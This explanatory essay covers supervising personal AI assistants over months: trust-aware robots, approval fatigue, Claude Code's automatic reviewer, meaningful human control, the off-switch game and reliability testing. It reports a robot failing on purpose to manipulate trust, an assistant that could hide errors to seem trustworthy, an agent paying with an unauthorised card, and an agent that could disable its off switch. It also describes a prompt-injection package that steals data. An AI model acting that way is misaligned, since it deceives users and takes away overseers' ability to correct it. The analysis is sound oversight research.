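The model leaves out the stakes, so buying the wrong brand of rice counts as much as booking the wrong flight. It also ignores the kind of error. Forgetting to order milk and buying a sofa nobody asked for count equally as failures, though Zhu and colleagues advise designers to give priority to preventing serious errors such as wrong actions. Finally, the model assumes that the person sees each result at once. Guo and Yang give the example of a home robot that reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment after the doctor has moved it. The person finds out only on arriving at the doctor's office. If the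 assistant overpays for insurance and the user never notices, the user will probably count that as a success.

### Agents that plan around trust

If an agent can estimate how much someone trusts it, it can take that into account when it decides what to do. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot arm that does this while clearing a table with a person. The table holds three plastic water bottles, a fish can and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for something, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The team scores points as follows:

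| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the planner can't see part of the state, here the person's trust. The robot keeps a probability for each possible level of trust and updates these probabilities when the person intervenes or lets it go ahead. It also predicts how its successes and failures will change that trust.

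In the model, the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the score they expect if they do. If they think the robot has a 60% chance of success with the glass, x is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9, or −1.8, and the probability is only 14%. If they come to think it has a 90% chance, the probability rises to 86%. For a bottle, the same change in belief only raises the probability from 65% to 71%, because dropping a bottle doesn't lower the score. The robot should therefore move the bottles first, while trust is low, and the glass later.

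Chen and colleagues compared this robot with one that ignored trust and started with the glass. With the trust-aware robot, people intervened on the glass 31% less often in an online experiment where 201 participants watched videos of the robot, and 71% less often in an experiment where 20 participants worked with a real arm. The trust-aware teams scored significantly more points in both experiments. Average trust developed in much the same way with both robots, so the gain came from attempting the glass at a better moment.

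The robot never failed in these experiments. In a later simulation, Chen and colleagues gave it a 90% chance of failing with the glass and let it fail on purpose with any object. The best plan was to try the can first and see whether the person intervened. If they didn't, the robot inferred high trust and failed on purpose with the bottles, so that the person would be more likely to take over when it reached for the glass.

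A second simulated robot tried to maximise trust instead of the team's score. It went for the glass first, partly because people were most likely to stop it then, and partly because a failure reduces trust less before much has built up. Over 10,000 runs it scored −1.65 on average, compared with −1.36 for the robot that maximised the score. The gap is small and depends on the chosen point values, but it shows that an agent can do its job worse when it tries to maximise trust.

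Over six months this could become a serious problem. In the worked example, one visible failure removes as much trust as 60 successes can restore. If builders reward an assistant for being trusted, it could therefore gain as much by hiding one bad purchase as by making 60 good ones. It might also avoid useful but difficult tasks, or report its successes and leave out its doubts. Guo and Yang suggest that a home robot could respond to an unexpected fall in trust with strategies to win it back. If the fall is deserved, the assistant should instead fix the fault and tell the user which earlier actions the fault may have affected.

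Failing on purpose is a poor way to lower excessive trust in a personal assistant. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, but a user who discovers one staged mistake may stop treating any mistake as honest evidence of what the assistant can do. Their robot arm couldn't speak, but an assistant can write, "I've got visa rules wrong twice this year, so please check this." *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), a paper on robots that work with the same person repeatedly, found in its experiments that correcting each side's beliefs about the other's intentions and capabilities raised both team performance and trust. This gives some reason to think that giving users an accurate picture of an assistant needn't lower their trust in it.

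### What experienced users do

The best evidence from everyday use comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined a large number of real sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People could approve the agent's actions one by one or let it approve them automatically.

New users let the agent work with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it returns to the user.

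Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions alongside automatic approval as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next step, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and stop it. This explanation is plausible, and dividing attention this way would be sensible if experienced users know where the agent tends to go wrong.

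The same figures are also consistent with experienced users catching a smaller share of problems. They interrupt more, but they may give the agent harder work in which more goes wrong. Suppose 10% of a new user's turns need an interruption and 25% of an experienced user's do. If every interruption comes in a turn that needs one, the new user, who interrupts 5% of turns, catches half of the problems, and the experienced user, who interrupts 9%, catches only 36%. The study doesn't include the number of turns that needed an interruption, so we can't tell which reading is right.

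Users interrupted the agent for several reasons, not only to correct it. About 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Supervision therefore depends partly on the agent recognising its own uncertainty.

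Growing trust may not explain all of the rise in automatic approval. Anthropic points out that manual approval was the default, so some users may have taken time to find the setting they wanted. People who disliked the agent may also have left before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users of a coding agent may not behave like people who ask an assistant to do everyday tasks, such as booking a dental appointment.

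### Approval fatigue

People don't necessarily check more when an agent asks for approval more often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, though a high approval rate could be appropriate because most requests are probably harmless.

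Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company running the study replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

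The testers weren't working on their own code and faced no bad consequences, so they may have been less careful than people are at work. The drop from 17% to 5% would be firm evidence that repeated requests cause inattention only if testers were assigned at random to see different numbers of requests beforehand. If hurried testers also triggered more requests, their haste could explain some of the drop. Even so, testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so approval was a very weak safeguard in this setting.

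Fatigue also leads people to turn off approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval requests disabled.

### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic's response was an "auto mode", in which software reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Actions that only read information go ahead, as do changes to files in the user's project, which are easy to reverse. A separate language model reviews the rest, such as commands that delete data or contact an outside service. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it then reasons about the case before making a final decision.

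The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead to a bad decision. It also withholds the web pages and files the agent has read, since an attacker may have planted instructions in them. Another program scans that material before the agent reads it and adds a warning if anything looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

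When the reviewer blocks something, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

| Test | Reviewer's error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents at Anthropic | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Missed 5.7% |
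| 1,053 planted commands from the experiment with testers | Missed 11% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those cases came from real work. There were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up some code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer for the six-month assistant could similarly treat "sort out the broadband" as consent to a two-year contract.

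The automatic reviewer blocked 800 planted commands that testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that the reviewer would have allowed. Adding these testers to the automatic review would have raised the share of planted commands caught by less than one percentage point. A careful person reading every request could do much better, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

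These error rates suggest what might happen over six months with the assistant. Suppose it takes 3,600 actions and one in a thousand is dangerous, or three or four in total. A user who catches 13.6% of the dangerous actions would let about three through. A reviewer that misses 17% would let through 0.6 on average, but it would also block about 14 harmless actions. Roughly five in six of its blocks would then be mistakes, and a user who saw them all might soon start overriding them without reading them. Sending each block back to the agent first therefore helps. The error rates come from coding and are unlikely to carry over exactly to messages and purchases.

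Most of this evidence comes from the company that sells the product. The outside tests are encouraging but limited. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but the attackers had developed their attacks against an older model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to run a helper program before testing. Running the helper looks like an ordinary part of what the user asked for, but the helper steals data.

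Other companies use similar reviewers. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. Anthropic reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Fewer interruptions should leave users more attention for the remaining questions, though users also see less of what the agent does in between.

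The kind of question also matters. Claude Code's users refused only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but they rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Plans may need more changes, so the difference doesn't prove that people check them better. But a plan does give the user something to judge, so the six-month assistant could show one plan for a trip, with the dates, total cost and cancellation terms, instead of making six separate requests to approve parts of it.

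### Learning when to rely on a robot

Experience can also make people more selective. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) had six blind people use a suitcase-shaped navigation robot in a museum in three separate weeks. The robot steers around obstacles while the person holds its handle. When people or objects blocked the way, participants could speak for themselves, move the obstacle, or press a button to make the robot say "Excuse me, please move" or ask for help. Another button played a spoken description of the surroundings.

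Participants first tried the robot's functions out of curiosity and later used them for particular purposes, such as asking for a description when they needed information about the place. They increasingly let the robot speak for them in noisy or crowded areas, but continued to handle social situations themselves in quieter ones. Earlier studies had reported that blind users preferred to take over such interactions, so this preference seems to depend a good deal on the setting.

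The same person came to rely on the robot more in one place but not in another, which a single trust score would miss. The study had six participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how common this pattern is, or how much of it was due to experience rather than the museum or fading novelty. It is still a useful example of people learning where help is worth having. It suggests that a user who lets the six-month assistant write messages to shops may still want to write to friends themselves, however well the assistant writes.

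### Does long use make people dependent?

Relying on an assistant selectively is different from being unable to manage without it. The evidence on this kind of dependence is mostly correlational. Mirsky and colleagues cite a randomised chatbot study from 2025 that linked dependence to heavier voluntary use but didn't establish that anything the researchers assigned caused the dependence.

Randomisation supports causal conclusions only about what the researchers assign. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the link between heavy use and dependence has several possible explanations. Heavy use might make people dependent, people who are already becoming dependent might use it more, or something like loneliness might cause both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary how much people use a chatbot and then measure how they cope without it.

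The findings on checking don't show whether repeated use makes people dependent on an agent. Automatic approval rises with experience among Claude Code's users, but this is only a correlation, and someone who switches it on may still be able to work without the agent. The blind participants changed over three weeks, but without a comparison group, their results can't show that repeated use caused the change. Selective use also isn't the same as dependence.

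A user who would miss appointments without the assistant depends on it much as others depend on a paper diary. Dependence is more worrying when users feel unable to decide anything without asking the assistant, or lose skills they may need when it fails. Zhu and colleagues recommend removing features that encourage dependence without helping with the task, including flattery, exaggerated claims of ability and language that encourages people to feel dependent. For example, the six-month assistant can remind its user about the dentist without adding, "You'd have forgotten this without me."

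## What keeps the person in meaningful control?

A user who approves every action an assistant takes can still have almost no influence over what happens, while one who depends heavily on it can still be in charge, much as a company director depends on an accountant. The term "meaningful human control" is meant to capture this difference. It comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where critics objected that an officer who presses a button whenever a light goes on isn't really controlling an attack. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues more generally that involving a person doesn't make them an effective supervisor, especially if the system works at a pace and scale they can't follow. It adds that meaningful human control is still a vague and contested concept in law.

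### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions that much later work builds on. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger collapse outside, know they ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. Their phobia doesn't respond to the reason to help, so they are not fully responsible for staying in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to things people do through machines.

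Their first condition, tracking, is that the system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons change, and when the facts that bear on those reasons change. Good results alone don't prove that a system does this. One image classifier told wolves from huskies very well, but it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, if the six-month assistant booked aisle seats because they were the cheapest, when its user wants them for a bad knee, it would switch to a window seat as soon as one cost less.

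The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. If different people hold these two kinds of understanding, nobody can properly answer for what happens. For example, the assistant's provider may know that it often misreads cancellation terms but expect users to check them. The user may accept responsibility for the bookings but believe the assistant has read the terms.

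Neither condition requires a person to be present at every action. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for having decided to drink and drive. Similarly, a user can exercise control in January over something the assistant does in June. Control also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Someone may be in full control of an assistant and tell it to send abusive messages to a former partner.

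### Approving everything or setting limits

Suppose Ruth and Owen use the same assistant. Ruth's asks before every action, and she taps "approve" without reading. Owen's acts without asking, within limits he spent an hour setting at the start: groceries up to £60 a week, no payments to anyone new, no messages to his family or his solicitor, and no appointments on Sundays.

Ruth takes part in thousands of decisions, but she would approve whatever the assistant proposed, so her approvals don't help it track her reasons. It may still serve her well if it has learned what she likes. Tracing is also weak, because she didn't know what she was buying, even though the records show her approval next to every purchase. Ruth is probably not unusual, since *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes a general tendency to passively accept what automated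 systems propose.

Owen doesn't approve any actions himself, but his limits make every action reflect some of his reasons. He understands what he has allowed and can answer for it. His control is incomplete because the assistant can still spend the £60 on food he dislikes. It also depends on the limits still fitting his life. If he loses his job in March, a budget that made sense in January may be too high.

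Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned the two conditions into four properties that designers can work on. Ruth and Owen compare as follows:

| Property | Ruth approves everything unread | Owen has set good limits |
|---|---|---|
| The system has an explicit set of situations in which it ought to operate, and the agent stays within them | Her approval is the only boundary, and it stops nothing | The boundary is clear, but he can't foresee every situation |
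| The person and the agent have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities | The assistant treats her taps as considered decisions | The pictures match in January but may not by June |
| The person has the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | She has the authority but doesn't use it | He has both, as long as he can see what is happening and change the limits |
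| Each action links back to a decision by someone aware of their responsibility | The link leads to a tap on a screen | The link leads to a limit that he chose |

For the third property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. They give the example of a manager who has the final say on hiring but only signs off on a program's recommendations. The same rule limits what a provider can fairly blame on Ruth. If the requests left out the price or the cancellation terms, she couldn't have judged them even if she had read every word.

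Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but don't claim they are sufficient. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Their framework can therefore show that Owen has more control than Ruth, but not whether he has enough to let the assistant handle his pension.

### How permissions accumulate

Over months, even a careful user like Owen tends to make exceptions. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper on how people and agents stay aligned during use, describes an agent booking work travel when the company's payment account is unavailable. The user writes, "Use my personal card this time; I will request reimbursement." On the next trip the agent proposes the personal card again, and the user accepts because it is convenient. After a few more trips, the user is routinely lending money to their employer and filling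 in forms to get it back.

The example is hypothetical but plausible. The user authorised one payment and never decided to make the card the default. Each acceptance made the arrangement look more settled but didn't show that it was still appropriate. The company account may have been working again for months.

In another example, the agent finds that the company account has expired, pays with a personal card saved on the booking page without asking, and reports only that the flight is booked. It has treated permission to book a flight as permission to decide who pays for it. A user who notices the charge can object to this more easily than to the gradual version.

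Permissions also combine in ways the user never considered. Suppose Owen grants one new standing permission a week, each of them sensible. After six months he has 26, which make 325 pairs. One permission lets the assistant act on invoices that arrive by email, and another, granted when he was hiring a builder, lets it pay new suppliers up to £200. Together they allow a stranger to send an invoice and receive £200. Requiring consent for each new permission, as gated exploration does, wouldn't prevent this, because Owen consented to each one.

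### What the remedies cost

Long and Chilton suggest that users should be able to see and edit an agent's permissions, and that the agent should prompt them to reconsider old ones. When the company account works again, it could ask, "Switch back?" This prompt takes little effort to answer because it comes when the reason for the exception has gone. But the agent must store the reason along with the permission and notice when the reason no longer applies. Long and Chilton propose these designs without testing them, and call for long-term studies of how such arrangements become routine.

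An expiry date is a simpler safeguard because it doesn't depend on the agent noticing anything. Permission to use the personal card could last for one booking, and permission to pay a builder could last until the end of the job. But a useful permission may lapse at a bad time, and the user is harmed if the assistant stops reordering a repeat prescription while they are in hospital. Expiry therefore suits permissions whose loss is only inconvenient. For medicines, it would be safer to send a warning well in advance and bring in a relative or pharmacist if the user doesn't answer.

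Periodic review lets the user look at permissions together, which is the only way to spot a bad combination. But a list of 26 permissions with a "renew all" button can cause the same approval fatigue as any long series of requests. Users would probably read a shorter list more carefully. It could include only permissions that can cost a lot of money, those the assistant hasn't used for two months, and those that could let an outsider trigger a payment.

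Spending limits work even when nobody is watching the assistant, but they have to cover totals. A limit of £50 per purchase still allows £1,000 a day if the assistant makes 20 purchases. A limit of £400 a month caps the loss at £2,400 over six months, however the assistant goes wrong. It will also block some purchases the user wants, such as an emergency plumber late in the month when little of the budget is left. Limits on scope can block useful actions too. Barring the assistant from writing to the user's family prevents embarrassing messages, but also stops it from telling the user's sister that the train is late.

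Making actions reversible gives the user time to catch a mistake. For example, the software might hold every email to a new contact for an hour. This helps only if the user looks within the hour, and it delays the email for anyone waiting for it. A reversible action can also become harder to undo once later actions depend on it. The user can cancel a hotel booking until Friday, but if the assistant buys a non-refundable flight on Wednesday to match it, cancelling the hotel still leaves the user paying for the flight.

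A log can link an action back to a human decision, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask. The entry "Flight booked, £212" is too brief to do this. A better one would be "Flight booked, £212, personal card, under your permission of 4 March for one payment", which lets the user see at once that the permission didn't cover the purchase. Such a log also creates a privacy risk, because it collects a detailed record of the user's life in one place. Few people will read it every day, but when something goes wrong, it can help them find out what happened.

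Finally, the user needs a reliable way to stop the assistant. Zhu and colleagues recommend that users should be able to override an agent or adjust its initiative at any time. For a personal assistant, a button that sends the language model a message saying "stop" is a weak way to do this, because it relies on the model to obey. A stronger way is to withdraw the assistant's access to the bank, the email account and the shops. Even that doesn't cancel orders already placed or subscriptions already running, so the user also needs a list of unfinished business, such as a flight the assistant has cancelled but not yet replaced.

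### The off-switch game

A way to stop the agent is also of little use if the agent has a reason to get around it. An agent with a fixed objective may have such a reason even if nobody designed it to protect itself. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has switched it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that the agent's uncertainty about what the person wants can remove this incentive.

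The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. The robot wants to maximise U but doesn't know what it is. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the person, which gives U.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which gives U, or switches the robot off, which gives 0.
- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.

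Suppose that the person knows U and always chooses what is better for them. They will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of U over the good cases, with every bad case replaced by 0. The gain from letting the person decide is

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the expected value, given what the robot believes. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the robot's best choice on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. The robot should then leave its switch alone, because being switched off tells it that the action would have been bad.

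Suppose the six-month assistant is thinking of accepting an invitation on its user's behalf. This is worth +10 if the user wants to go and −40 if they don't. If the probability that they want to go is 0.9, accepting without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If the user can veto the invitation first, the bad case is worth 0 and the total is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The veto therefore adds 4. After months of learning, the assistant is more confident and the veto adds less:

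| Probability that the user wants to go | Accept without asking | Let the user veto | Gain from the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.975 | 8.75 | 9.75 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |

In the game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, asking the person doesn't reduce the payoff. If each consultation instead reduces it by 1 because it takes time and attention, the assistant should ask when its confidence is below 0.975. At 0.99 it should accept the invitation without asking, because the chance of a veto adds only 0.4 to the expected payoff, less than the 1 lost by asking.

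That is reasonable if the 0.99 is right. But suppose the user has started to find evenings out exhausting, hasn't told anyone, and now wants to accept only 70% of such invitations. Accepting one without asking is then worth 7 − 12 = −5, while the assistant still believes it is worth 9.5. Asking would be worth 7 − 1 = 6. The assistant has also stopped receiving the vetoes that would have shown it the change.

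The assistant can partly remedy this by allowing for changes it hasn't seen. In this example, asking becomes worthwhile again once the assistant puts the chance of such a change above about 5%. If 2% of users change in this way each month, the chance reaches 5.9% after three months without a question. The permission to accept invitations should then expire after about three months, or sooner, since one answer also informs later decisions. The interval depends on how much harm a mistake does. If the harm from an unwanted acceptance were 400 instead of 40, the veto would still add 4 at a confidence of 0.99, and the assistant should ask every time.

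### When the person makes mistakes

The argument so far assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate how badly this assumption can fail with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool with no adult. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it.

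Adults make mistakes too. Let c be the share of bad actions that the user stops, and f the share of good actions they stop by mistake. Ignoring the burden of asking, the veto in the invitation example adds 4c − 9f to the expected value when the assistant is 90% confident, and 0.4c − 9.9f when it is 99% confident. Ruth stops nothing, so c and f are zero and her veto adds nothing. A careful user who catches every bad action but wrongly refuses one good action in twenty adds 3.55 at 90% confidence. At 99%, the same user's veto lowers the expected value by about 0.1, so the assistant's expected result is better without it.

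In the off-switch game, a robot that acts without consulting the person can also disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot which is certain of what the person wants will defer only to someone who always chooses correctly. An assistant built on this principle would therefore have the least reason to accept correction when it was most confident, even if it was wrong. This is more serious than asking too seldom, because the assistant could also prevent the person from stopping it. A confident assistant may ask less often, but the power to stop it should lie with the bank or the email provider, where the assistant's own calculation has no effect. The hard prohibitions in Electric Elves worked similarly, since no expected benefit could outweigh them.

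Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a fallible person makes mistakes most often when little is at stake. That fits someone who thinks about each decision, but a tired user who approves everything will let large mistakes through as easily as small ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and human error typically unrealistic. It works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of error, and finds that the choice depends on five statistics. This makes the theory more general, but someone still has to measure how often real users make each kind of mistake.

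Another objection is that the game covers a single decision, in which the person is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn about U from them, and then decide for itself. An assistant that can read its user's email has many such sources.

Designers also can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible. Although an overconfident agent is hard to correct, too much uncertainty makes it less useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of options it has to choose between. The proof also applies only to an agent that maximises expected value for the person. Language models learn their behaviour in training and don't necessarily make this calculation, so the result can guide designers but doesn't predict how any current assistant will behave.

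### Whether the person can still do the task

A veto is also less useful if the person loses the skill to recognise a bad action. The best-known recent evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined how well doctors did without the software after they had begun using it routinely.

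*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. In the three months before AI software was introduced at the centres, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences.

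The drop is large enough to matter for patients, but the study doesn't prove that AI caused it. The researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the software. The patients may have differed in unmeasured ways, or detection may already have been falling. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skills.

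A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
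|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the software was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, but almost all of that gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. Their trial also can't rule out a moderate lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations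 in the last phase, and the count left out small polyps.

Even a temporary loss of skill could be a problem for the six-month assistant, because its user has to supervise it while using it, as in the Polish study. But spotting a growth on a moving image is very different from noticing that a week's plans leave no time for lunch, so we can't estimate from either study how much skill an assistant's user would lose. A cautious user could spend an hour or so each month planning a week by hand, both to stay in practice and to check whether they still can.

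### Does human oversight work at all?

Ben Green argues that laws and policies rely on human oversight far more than the evidence justifies. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, for example in courts or welfare offices. Green found that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, because they defer to the algorithms' bad advice and often override good advice. He also found that requiring oversight makes harmful systems look acceptable, since an agency can point to the official who signed the decision. That official then takes the blame for faults in software they didn't choose or build.

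Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review the plan and reject it.

Defenders of meaningful human control can accept much of this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also reject the idea that having a human present is enough, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against treating people as scapegoats. They see failures of oversight as a reason to design systems that people can control. Green's criticism still applies to any such design until someone has tested it with real users. The testers who approved most of the dangerous coding commands show how weak an untested safeguard can be.

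Another reply is that the user of a personal assistant knows their own wishes better than an official using a government algorithm knows a stranger's circumstances. The user also suffers the consequences of mistakes and can stop using the assistant at any time. These advantages help when the user is choosing a restaurant, but less when a decision needs expertise they don't have, such as comparing two insurance contracts. Unlike the official, the user has no colleague or court to check their decisions.

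A more practical reply is to depend less on people's attention. A spending limit works while the user is asleep, and an automatic reviewer can catch more dangerous actions than a bored person does. But software can't be held responsible for what happens, so tracing requires someone at the provider who understands how the reviewer fails and accepts responsibility for its failures. Without that person, nobody is accountable for the remaining mistakes, even though there may be fewer of them.

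### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into law. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
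- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is close to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule that responsibility shouldn't exceed authority or ability. Green's objection still partly holds, because a person can know about automation bias and give in to it anyway. How well these requirements work will depend largely on whether providers have to show that overseers catch errors, or only that the screen has a stop button.

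These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law regulates. A home-care robot could belong to the second group, depending on what it does.

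An assistant that only manages one person's calendar, messages and shopping probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it even after those dates. It might apply if the user ran a small business and had the same assistant screen job applicants. For private use, it is mostly up to the provider whether to include the expiry dates, logs and stop described above, and the user can set only the limits the provider offers.

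## How can reliability over months be tested?

The usual way to test an agent is to give it a set of tasks and count how many it gets right. That works for an agent that does one job and stops. Six months of service is much harder to test, because a rare mistake has thousands of chances to happen and the user, the software and the agent's memory all change during that time.

### How many flawless actions it takes

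At one serious error per thousand actions, the six-month assistant has only about a 2.7% chance of getting through its 3,600 actions without one. Suppose its builders want that chance to be 95%. The error rate p then has to satisfy

(1 − p)^3600 = 0.95

which makes p about one in 70,000.

To demonstrate such a rate, testers could let the assistant work until it has taken enough actions without a serious error. If the true rate were one serious error in 70,000 actions, the chance of seeing none in n actions would be (1 − 1/70,000)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 210,000. After that many actions without a serious error, the testers can be 95% confident that the assistant meets the target. One assistant working with one user would need almost 29 years to take that many actions.

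The test is also very strict. An assistant that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing. To have an 80% chance, an assistant would need an error rate of about one in 940,000, which is about 13 times better than the target. If the testers see one error, they need about 333,000 actions in total instead of 210,000.

### Why failures come in clusters

These figures treat each action as an independent trial, but real failures depend heavily on the task. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of an agent running on GPT-5 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

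Testers therefore learn little about the tasks an assistant can't do by repeating one it can. Suppose the assistant never fails at everyday requests, but one action in a thousand is unusual, such as dealing with a funeral or a hospital admission, and it makes a serious error in a tenth of those. Testers who use only everyday requests could record 210,000 actions without an error, even though a real user would have about a 30% chance of a serious error within six months.

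Failures also cluster in time, since one false note in memory can spoil every later action that relies on it. Testers can allow for this by counting people instead of actions, because then it doesn't matter how errors cluster within one person's period of use. If 59 people each use the assistant for six months and none has a serious error, testers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such periods are free of serious errors, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%.

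The total is still about 210,000 actions, but the 59 people now have to be independent of each other. They aren't entirely, because all 59 assistants change at once if the provider replaces the language model.

### Errors that someone can undo

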